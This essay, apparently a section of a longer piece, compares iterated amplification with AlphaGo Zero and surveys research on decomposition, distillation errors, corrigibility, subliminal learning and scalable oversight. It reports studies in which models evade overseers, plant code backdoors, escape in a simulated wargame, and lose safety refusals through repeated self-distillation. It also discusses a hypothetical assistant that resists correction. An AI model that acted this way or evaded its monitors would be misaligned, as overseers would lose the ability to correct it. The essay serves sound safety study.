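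The errors are more useful, because they show that careful judges could still be wrong when the evidence they needed was spread across the text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. Other parts of the review made clear that they were adults, but no single short quotation did. Some true claims failed because a reviewer had conveyed an opinion through a whole paragraph without stating it.

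Requiring every step to pass also makes the method fragile. The largest arguments had about four steps. If judges recognise a sound step 90% of the time, they will approve all four steps of a sound argument only about 66% of the time. A single bad judgment decides the result, whereas one bad evaluation in Go does limited damage because the search averages over many positions.

### Summarising a novel in parts

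OpenAI tried decomposition on a task that is easy to split. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into sections, the model summarised them, and it then summarised groups of those summaries until one was left. With each section, the model also received summaries of the preceding text.

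People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on a reward learned from their choices. They could do this quickly because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which might be a few pages of the novel or a set of earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting such data from people who had read the whole book would cost over 50 times as much per example.

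The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

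The summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries of individual parts. Errors in the lowest-level summaries had carried through to the final ones. If each round keeps an important detail 80% of the time, only about half of such details survive three rounds. The people rating the higher-level summaries saw only the summaries one level down, so they could not tell what those had left out.

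When someone asks for the heroine's hand in *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a marriage proposal because it saw only that passage, and not the rest of the chapter, which makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about details that matter only in hindsight, as in a mystery, and about feelings that build up through many small signs. Each sign may be too minor to include in a chapter's summary, even if together they are the book's main theme. A better model might avoid the mistake about the dance by guessing from the style of the period, but it could not recover a theme that every earlier summary had dropped.

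The experiment covers only part of iterated amplification. The program that cut up the books did not choose which questions to ask, and the researchers did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary. The experiment did show that people can give useful training signals on a task too long for them to do from start to finish.

### Can hard problems be split up?

These failures all happened because someone needed information that was somewhere else. Researchers disagree about whether this is a practical difficulty or a reason to expect the whole approach to fail.

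Thousands of people can build an aircraft that none of them could build alone, which suggests that large problems can be divided, but engineers on a project share a lot of context. A team designing a laser instrument may find that the best solution to a problem with the laser is to change the software, or that the customer never needed the feature that caused the problem. Someone has to understand several parts of the project to notice this. Ten engineers who talk constantly can do so, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each may not include anyone who understands enough.

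If developers want to use the method for AI alignment, it also has to work on nearly every subproblem that matters, not just many. A subproblem that can't be divided, because one mind has to consider all its parts together, could delay work on the rest.

The main reply is that copies of a model, unlike employees, can all have the same aim, and economists trace many of the inefficiencies of large organisations to conflicting interests. But coordination can be difficult even without such conflict. During the pandemic, the members of one shared house trusted each other but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about guests and takeaway food. Most of the negotiation stopped once they charged each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection. The charge gave them an easy way to tell each other what things were worth, and copies of a model would need one too.

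Copies have a clearer advantage in learning to work together. A company has to train every new employee, but a good procedure learned by one model is available to all its copies. One prominent critic of decomposition accepted this point and thought researchers should therefore test such procedures on people. The relay players had almost no time to develop such procedures.

Size may also create a problem. In a very large tree of questions, some assistant will eventually ignore its question and send back an urgent message about something else. If the message is persuasive, the next assistant passes it on, whether or not it is true. The messages that reach the top would then be the most persuasive of an enormous number. This would happen even if everyone involved were honest. Unlike a Go program, a chain of cooperative assistants has no opponent looking for refutations unless the designers add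 one.

Even a person working alone divides up a problem. Someone who spends a year on a proof works on one question at a time and relies on notes from earlier sessions. One of the relay players said the experience felt like returning to an old project of their own. But a person working alone remembers far more than their notes contain. The disagreement therefore depends on how much information has to pass between the pieces of the problem, and whether anyone can know in advance what that information is.

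*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem can be broken down recursively, and that doing so can exponentially reduce the context needed at any one time. A model that calls copies of itself and holds S units of information at a time can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S. A standard model without such calls would need a context whose length is exponential in S.

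The theorem rules out the claim that some computable problems cannot be divided. It doesn't show that anyone can find the division, or that the pieces will mean anything to a person. A computer comparing two transport plans works in tiny steps, but no one could tell from a single step which plan was better. The theorem also applies only after someone has defined the problem exactly, which is a large part of the work for pensions or transport.

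### Language models that divide their own work

Language models have made these questions easier to test, since researchers no longer have to recruit a hundred volunteers. The clearest success is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed a version with over a million steps without a mistake, whereas a model that gets 1% of steps wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred steps.

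MAKER uses a separate model call for each step and repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, the errors are independent, and wrong calls always agree. With a required lead of three votes, about one step in a million goes wrong, which is still too many. With a lead of four, the rate is about one in 96 million, and the whole puzzle has about a 99% chance of success. Voting doesn't help if the model consistently outputs the same wrong move, so MAKER also discards answers that show signs of confusion.

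Splitting the work was not enough by itself. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports an experiment on the same puzzle in which a model continued from the current position for a fixed number of moves per prompt. The results were not significantly better than when the model tried to solve the puzzle in one go. MAKER divided the work further and checked every piece.

The puzzle also avoids the difficulty that defeated the relay players, because the positions of all the discs fit in a line or two and every call can include everything that matters. MAKER is strong evidence that many small steps can be made reliable, but it provides little evidence about work where the relevant facts are scattered.

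Other experiments have tested whether models can decide for themselves how to divide a task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduced DOLORES, a system that breaks tasks into a structure of smaller ones. It beat every other method in 11 of 12 comparisons, though it used a lot of computation. But much of its skill in dividing tasks came from people, through examples of good decompositions in its prompt. Without those examples, scores fell by an average of 70%, even when the researchers replaced them with written principles or left the rest of the system in place.

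The best way to divide a task also depends on which model will solve the pieces. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) makes this argument for programs that a model has to infer from sample inputs and outputs. Small models without special training gained only slightly from splitting these tasks for themselves, with one going from 5 tasks solved out of 200 to 15. This study and the DOLORES study both used open models well behind the best available in 2026, so stronger models may need less help.

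In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), researchers gave models long documents and tools for delegating parts of them to copies of themselves. Most models used the tools poorly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, did slightly better, assigning sections to copies when it was running short of space. Trial and error was too slow to teach the skill at a modest cost, so the researchers trained a model on examples of one strategy. It then learned to combine ways of delegating to suit the task. In a counting problem, for instance, the top-level model has to choose which categories to count and pass them to the copies, or their totals cannot be combined.

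This suggests that models can learn to divide work, much as Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2018, when their own model learned to do so from a short algorithm. But untrained models did better when they could read the entire document than when they had to delegate the reading. GPT-3 had to read a novel in pieces because its context window was small. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so splitting it may only lose information.

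The person supervising the models still reads at the same speed. Iterated amplification divides a question partly so that a human can follow each step and combine the answers. A model that reads all 900 pages of the pension plan at once may be more likely to find the false assumption about saving, but the official then has to decide whether to believe the model.

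## The distillation step: whether skill and aims survive repeated copying

A distilled model is rarely an exact copy of the process it learned from. It then helps produce the answers that train its successor, so a mistake can pass from one generation to the next. AlphaGo Zero could play well with a rough copy because its search made up for the network's mistakes on every move. Christiano's proposal has no fixed search rule to correct the copy's mistakes, and it requires the copy to keep the person's aims as well as their skill.

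### How copying errors add up

Suppose that imperfect copying makes 1% of a new model's answers wrong, and that the person working with the model catches a tenth of the errors it inherited from earlier rounds. The error rate then follows a simple rule:

```
error next round = r × error this round + d
```

Here r is the share of old errors that survive a round, and d is the error rate that copying adds each round. With r = 0.9 and d = 1%, the error rate goes from 1% to 1.9% and then 2.71%, and levels off at d / (1 − r), which is 10%. It levels off at 2% if the person catches half the old errors, and rises by a percentage point every round if she catches none. r can also be greater than 1, because one wrong answer from an assistant can spoil several answers that rely on it. In Christiano's example, a one-in-a-million fault doubles each round, so r = 2.

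Mathematicians have proved a similar result for approximate policy iteration, in which the value estimates contain errors. After many rounds, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

```
2γε / (1 − γ)²
```

This applies to a single agent that collects rewards over an endless series of steps. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps counts as 0.81. ε (epsilon) is the largest error in the value estimates across all situations and rounds. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2013) gives the full version, which also covers the early rounds and a family of related methods.

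The formula can be derived from the simplest method in that family. Each round includes a one-step lookahead, which multiplies the old errors by γ, and then adds a new error of up to ε. By the same sum as before, the error levels off at ε / (1 − γ). An agent that chooses actions using these estimates can lose up to 2γ / (1 − γ) times that amount. The loss includes a factor of 2 because the estimate may be too high for a bad action and too low for a good one, and it is divided by 1 − γ because the agent may repeat its mistake at every later step.

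For ε = 0.01, the results are:

| Discount factor γ | Error in the estimates, ε / (1 − γ) | Bound on the loss | Most that any policy can earn, if each reward is between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 198 | 100 |

No policy can lose 198 when the most it could earn is 100, so in the second case the bound rules nothing out. That doesn't mean the method will fail, because a bound this loose gives almost no information about how the method will actually perform.

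Lesner and Scherrer prove that the bound can't be improved without changing the method, though they say people commonly believe it is too pessimistic for practical use. Their proof uses an artificial example, a row of positions in which moving left has no penalty and staying put has one. The estimate is 0.01 too low at one position and 0.01 too high at the next, and this pair of errors moves one position along the row each round. With γ = 0.9, the agent eventually chooses to stay forever at a position where the penalty is nearly 0.18 per step, for a total loss of 1.8. This requires the errors to fall in exactly the wrong place every time, which seems unlikely in ordinary training.

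Other results are more encouraging. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives a bound that depends only on the errors in later rounds, so early errors eventually stop affecting it. If the policies also converge, the bound might shrink by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ), which would reduce 198 to about 2. Lesner and Scherrer get a similar improvement by cycling through recent policies instead of using only the latest. With γ = 0.99 and the last hundred policies, their bound is about 3.1.

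### Why the bound does not carry over to Go

A win in Go counts the same after 300 moves as after 100, so the discount factor γ is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

The same difficulty affects the mathematics of search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that each level of AlphaZero's search shrinks the error in the value estimates by a factor of γ. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) proves a version of this for games in which both players move at once, where a search D levels deep multiplies the worst error by γ to the power D. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same factor in a bound for the whole training loop. A ten-level search would cut the error to 35% of its original size with γ = 0.9 and to 90% with γ = 0.99, but would guarantee no reduction with γ = 1. These proofs also assume that the search considers every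 move at each level, whereas AlphaGo Zero follows selected branches.

Go also has two players. A single agent that improves its policy makes definite progress, but a player who improves against the current opponent may become weaker against others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always learns to beat the last opponent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) extends some of the single-agent error bounds to games between two opponents. But Winnicki and Srikant point out in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) that the simple form of policy iteration provably converges in such games only under very restrictive assumptions. They show that choosing moves by lookahead makes it converge exponentially fast.

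So the theory gives no useful figure for how much copying errors could have limited AlphaGo Zero. Its playing record is better evidence. The program improved greatly over nearly 200 rounds of copying, so the errors did not build up enough to stop it from improving.

### When the imitation is not exact

These results concern lost reward, but a copy can keep all of the original's skill and still behave differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on AI alignment, raised this objection with Christiano in 2018. He considered imitation the most interesting part of the proposal, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. He wanted to know how quickly this advantage disappears as the imitation becomes less exact.

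Whether the copy is safe depends on the kind of error copying introduces. If the copy behaves just like the person but is slightly less clever, it is probably still safe. If we know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, it may differ in any way that people can't detect.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily check that the program works by running it on a few thousand cubes, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. Training on the test rewards the program for solving cubes, whether or not it also sends signals. Exact imitation would avoid this problem, since the copy would have only the properties of the person being imitated.

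But exact imitation may take more ability than doing the task well. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, the nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one whose play a scholar could not tell apart from his. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be very powerful, and its developers would need some other way to make sure it was imitating them faithfully.

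Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped that a stronger overseer with some access to the model's internal workings could recognise harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations where the model was most likely to behave badly. An imperfect copy might then make many mistakes, none of them dangerous. He expected both tasks to be hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would largely lose hope for his approach.

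They had also discussed training a million different predictors of human behaviour and discarding those that made false predictions. Christiano accepted that a millionfold slowdown would make the scheme useless, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about this method and preferred others.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

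Even perfect copies might be unsafe in combination. For example, a thousand honest clerks could each add up one column of a pension plan. If the plan as a whole cheats pensioners, none of the clerks can see it, so their honesty doesn't prevent it.

Yudkowsky made this argument with philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, so the whole system arguably understands a language that he doesn't. If the answers include an order at a restaurant, his taste in food has no effect on it. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, a person's good intentions can guide only the decisions that person understands. A large group of people who each work for a day might together design something that none of them understands, and then their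 good intentions would not protect anyone.

Christiano replied that his case did not depend on good parts always making a good whole. He thought misalignment came from particular kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever will get the highest approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them into more capable systems without introducing it, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search together, and that the approach would then fail. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to run experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

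Yudkowsky also argued in the exchange that AlphaGo's alignment came from an exact measure of winning. He asked Christiano to imagine a network that finds slightly better Go moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to go straight to the state the first reaches after 100 cycles, run that one for another 200 cycles, and so on. If nobody ever scores a game, the network settles on whatever moves it comes to favor and has no signal for when they stop improving. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He expected people to eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

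AlphaGo Zero's strength can't settle this dispute, because match results measure only winning. Suppose its network had learned to favour moves in the upper left of the board when several moves were equally good. It would win just as often, so its rating would not reveal this tendency. In Go this would be harmless, but it is the same kind of extra property as the phone signals in the Rubik's Cube program. AlphaGo Zero's search also passed numbers up a tree and used them according to a fixed rule. It did not combine the judgements of people who each understood only part of a problem.

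### Whether small errors repair themselves

If any small change in aims were permanent, a long series of copies would almost certainly go wrong. Christiano gave a reason to expect otherwise in *Corrigibility* (2017). He called an AI system corrigible if it helps people check whether they built it correctly, fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, and remain in control.

An ordinary agent with slightly wrong preferences will want its successors to share them, so the error persists or grows. A corrigible agent instead wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about what those are, but it knows the overseer would want the mistake fixed.

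In the transport example, the tram was the better choice if an hour of a passenger's time was worth more than about £4.17. Suppose the city values an hour at £4, but the model has learned to value it at £5. A model that acted to preserve its own figure would recommend the tram and teach the next model to do the same. A corrigible model would show the person the figure it used, and the person could change it to £4 before the next round of training.

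In terms of the earlier formula, Christiano was arguing that r is less than 1 for small errors in aims. He described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that systems that start anywhere near it tend to move towards the centre. During amplification, too, a group of models working together may drift away from what the person wants, but they will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy their corrigibility. Developers would then mainly have to prevent rare, serious failures.

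An agent might accept correction only because doing so helped it achieve a long-term goal it shared with the overseer. If its goal differed even slightly from the overseer's, it would have a reason to resist. Christiano instead wanted agents that accept correction because the overseer wants them to. He thought this would be fairly easy to learn, since predicting that people object to deception is easier than devising a good deception, and a smarter system should be better at predicting these objections.

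Yudkowsky thought this seemed easy only from a human point of view. He also warned that a system might be corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasoned, rather than being a separate principle the system could reconsider.

Another critic imagined an assistant that grows fond of someone other than its supervisor. It resolves to help the supervisor unless the supervisor tries to hurt this person. The exception seems harmless and may never come up, but the assistant is no longer fully corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike machine, and thought the argument for the basin was one too.

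Christiano called his argument simplified and "not at all formal". He also acknowledged that if a system learns to be corrigible from examples, as it would in distillation, that lesson can fail in unfamiliar situations like any other, so corrigibility can't be the protection against such failures. Someone could accept the general aim without expecting the training loop to achieve it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) distinguishes two foundations of Christiano's work, the idea of an agent that doesn't lie because its supervisors wouldn't want it to, and the algorithms for building such an agent.

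### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on language models show that copying a model can transfer more than intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

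Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation for cases where the teacher and student start as the same network. The change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly alters the numbers it produces. When the student learns to match those numbers, its settings move in the same direction as the teacher's, and it comes to favour cats too. A person who read the training data would find only ordinary lists of numbers. The effect could matter for iterated amplification because developers would probably keep training one model from round to round.

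Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is fragile. It depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest fixed. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. In one test, a student trained to like wolves named them 50% of the time when the instructions matched those used in training, 20% with different instructions, and 13% with none.

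In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect under a wider range of conditions. A small model picked up preferences even when they trained the whole model, and the teacher and student did not have to start as the same network. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
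|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting settings, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was therefore usually weak between unrelated models, but there were exceptions. One student in the third group increased its preference by 61 points.

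Tang and colleagues also tested training closer to AlphaGo Zero's. The student writes a text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, much as the Go network learns from the search's probabilities. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently this way, and with less training. When they removed the names of ten animals from these probabilities, the effect shrank sharply, but some of it remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

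Testing a teacher does not fully reveal what it will pass on to its students. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference. When they moved the statements expressing it from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the original trait can miss the change.

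The experiments by Tang and colleagues show that reading the training data is not a sufficient safeguard, because the student can learn things that a reader would not find in it. But a liking for cats is very different from a harmful aim, and the models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

Distillation can also lose behaviour that the teacher had. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how it can concentrate a model on its teacher's most probable outputs and make rarer ones less likely. In its experiments, aligning a model before distilling it gave better and more consistent results than aligning it afterwards. Iterated amplification also aligns first, since the person takes part in every answer before the model learns it. But a rare behaviour could fade over many rounds. If each copy kept 90% of the previous model's tendency to ask for help in unusual cases,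 only about 12% would remain after 20 copies.

### Safe models that become unsafe through repetition

The closest test of repeated copying comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They studied self-distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if it had been given some extra text, even when it hasn't. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next step. This has the same structure as iterated amplification, with the extra text in place of a person and a team of assistants.

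The researchers began with two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a single harmless remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". At first, these remarks did not make either model more likely to help with harmful requests.

Repeated training on the models' own answers made them steadily less safe. With "Excellent" as the remark, Qwen3's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. In these runs, the teacher wrote the answers. When the student wrote them and the teacher only supplied probabilities, final compliance was between 47% and 57%. Both models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions, so a test of ability would not have revealed the problem.

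The researchers also replaced the fixed remark with comments from a simulated user who praised the model for refusing. Qwen3 still became less safe, reaching 64% in the worst case. Training on randomly chosen harmless questions did not cause this change, but the researchers found a selection of harmless questions that raised Qwen3's figure to 83%. Of the Qwen3 models tested, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, changed the most.

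Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round enlarges the change. Safety training often works mainly by making a model begin with a refusal, so a small change to those first words can have a large effect. A remark telling the model not to help had no harmful effect, which fits this explanation, but the researchers haven't confirmed it.

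Christiano's argument by induction requires every step to preserve safety. Here the first model was safe and each step looked harmless, but safety still disappeared. This does not refute the argument, because the steps did not preserve safety. But developers could not have learned this by checking the first model and the extra text.

The experiment differs from Christiano's proposal in several ways. The remark did not improve the answers, and nobody reviewed them between rounds. A reviewer might have noticed the first unsafe answer and stopped the process. The reported figures also come from the point in training when the models scored worst on safety, and with enough further training their answers turned into nonsense. Finally, a model that stops refusing has lost a behaviour but has not necessarily gained a new goal.

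### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

Go provides evidence that skill gained through repeated copying can have serious gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Their programs won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of play, yet lost to human amateurs. KataGo is extremely strong on average but very weak in situations that its self-play rarely or never produced. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, but none withstood newly trained opponents. One version was trained against successive attackers over nine rounds and learned to beat all of them, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of its games against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that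 self-play itself may be the cause, since a program that plays only against its equal may never explore the positions it misjudges. The same could happen to a person and a model who share a blind spot. The worst case also matters more for aims than it does in Go, because a system that behaves well on average could still do great harm once.

### Chains of overseers

Before relying on a new model, developers could have a trusted, somewhat weaker model oversee it. The new model would then become the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well such a chain would work.

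"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and uses Elo ratings to estimate the overseer's chance of winning. The whole chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every game. Shorter steps make each game easier for the overseer but add games it could lose.

Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is easier than evading oversight, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage against a model of equal ability. If every point of ability adds a point of skill in the game, the chances are:

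| Number of steps | Evading model's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 points | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one or eight. Engels and colleagues proved that without the overseer's initial advantage, a single step would be best.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured how language models performed in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden fault in a computer program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company. The paper used these results to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 Elo points more capable, using the best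 number of steps for each game. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The games differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more, but only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. These differences suggest that the choice of oversight method could matter as much as the number of steps.

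All these rates are far too low for a system that could do serious damage, and even a much higher rate would be inadequate over repeated uses. With a 1% risk of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 uses. But the figures are rough because the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, which may not resemble real deception, and estimated general ability from a public ranking that reflects users' preferences. They also measured only single steps, then calculated the result for a chain of them.

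Iterated amplification would give the overseer more help than these games do. In the games, the overseer is a single model weaker than the one it oversees. Christiano wanted the overseer to be a person working with many copies of the previous model, who together would be stronger than the new model. If that help added 200 points to the overseer's skill at each of the four steps in the example, the chance of success would rise from 33% to 68%.

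That calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. This may not hold for models copied from one another. If the first overseer fails to recognise a certain kind of fault, and its successors learn from its judgements, they may all miss it.

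## The win signal: what it does in Go and what can replace it

AlphaGo Zero determines the winner of each game by counting stones and territory, which takes no skill at Go. Everything the program learns depends on that count. Iterated amplification has no equivalent, so something else has to keep its answers directed at the right goal.

### Where the rules enter the loop

AlphaGo Zero (Silver et al.) uses the scoring rule in two places. When a simulation reaches a finished position during a search, the program scores that position by the rules instead of using the network's estimate. When a real game ends, the same rule gives the result z, and training moves the network's value estimate v towards z.

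In the opening, a search of 1,600 simulations stops far from the end of the game, so only the game result z connects the value estimate v to winning. Near the end, some simulations finish the game and are scored, which gives the search some exact values. The program could probably work without scoring simulations, since MuZero learned Go by searching with its own predictions and used the rules only for the final result.

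Suppose the programmers removed the rule from both places and trained v to match the average value that the search found. If v were zero in every position, every search would return an average of zero, and training would leave v unchanged. With all moves valued equally, only the bonus for high priors would guide the search, so the visits would roughly follow the priors and π would be close to p. Training would then barely change the policy, except that the random noise would push it towards random play. The loop therefore has a fixed point that has nothing to do with winning.

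Many other networks would also agree with their own searches forever, such as one that gave Black an advantage of 0.4 in every position. In practice, a new network's values would be arbitrary and uneven, and the search would look for ways to reach whatever positions happened to score well. AlexMennen used this as an example of a program that is capable but poorly aligned.

A reversed score would do even more damage. If a programmer swapped the winner and the loser in both places, search, self-play and training would run normally, and the training loss would fall as usual. After three days, the program would be extremely good at losing, because new networks would pass the 400-game test by losing more often than the old ones.

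### A game with one wrong verdict

A smaller game shows how far a single error can spread. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player facing three has to leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player facing four or five can leave three and win. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses whenever the number left is a multiple of three.

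Now suppose a judge permanently marks a pile of three counters as a win for the player to move, and a program uses that label to work out the value of every larger pile.

| Counters | True result for the player to move | Correct move | Result with the wrong verdict | Move the program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loss | None wins | Win (the judge's verdict) | None, since the game has ended |
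| 4 | Win | Take 1 | Loss | Either, since both look lost |
| 5 | Win | Take 2 | Win | Take 1 |
| 6 | Loss | None wins | Win | Take 2 |
| 7 | Win | Take 1 | Loss | Either, since both look lost |
| 8 | Win | Take 2 | Win | Take 1 |
| 9 | Loss | None wins | Win | Take 2 |

From three counters upward, two-thirds of the values are wrong. The values for five and eight are right only by luck, and the program still chooses the wrong move there. With five counters, it takes one and leaves four. Under the real rules, its opponent could then take one, leave three, and win. The program reasons correctly from one pile to the next, so all the errors come from one false starting point.

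Playing to the end would expose the error. A player with three counters would lose every game against an opponent who took what was left. Training on those results would lower the value of three counters to −1. The next search from four counters would find that leaving three is a good move, and the correction would spread to six, seven, nine and beyond. AlexMennen pointed out that AlphaGo Zero corrects overrated positions in the same way.

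None of this happens if the judge stops every game at three counters and announces the winner. The result z is then wrong too, and more training only makes the program better at reaching three counters on its own turn. Its predictions match the judge's verdicts exactly, so nothing inside the training loop reveals a problem.

A judge that makes random errors would do less harm than one that is consistently wrong. If the judge gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, a player with three counters would average −0.8 instead of −1. That is still a loss, so the program would choose the right move from every larger pile. In general, an error rate of e gives an average of −(1 − 2e), which stays negative as long as e is below one half.

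### Training a model on its own majority answers

Agreement among a language model's own answers is one of the simplest substitutes for a win signal. The model answers the same question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards answers that match it. The vote is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models in this way on the questions of several standard tests, without using the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses for the vote, and 32 of them went into training. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that specialises in mathematics:

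| Test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the gains came close to those from training on the correct answers. After training, a single answer from the model was also more accurate than a majority vote by the original model. This is surprising, because the original model's votes were the first labels it learned from. Zuo and colleagues explained that as the model improved, its votes improved too, so it kept getting better labels to learn from, much like AlphaGo Zero's network.

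Some of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller model in the study correctly answered only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions, but 36.3% of the mid-level ones. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. Training shortened them to 624 tokens and raised accuracy by 45 percentage points on the easiest level, compared with 17 on the hardest. Before training, the model may have been able to solve many of the easiest problems but run out of space or failed to state a clear answer.

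The labels were often wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 8 twice and eight other wrong numbers once each. The vote picks 8. The two attempts that gave 8 are wrongly rewarded, but the other eight correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. Zuo and colleagues called this a "lucky hit" and used it to explain why training still worked. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because in this example training encourages only wrong answers.

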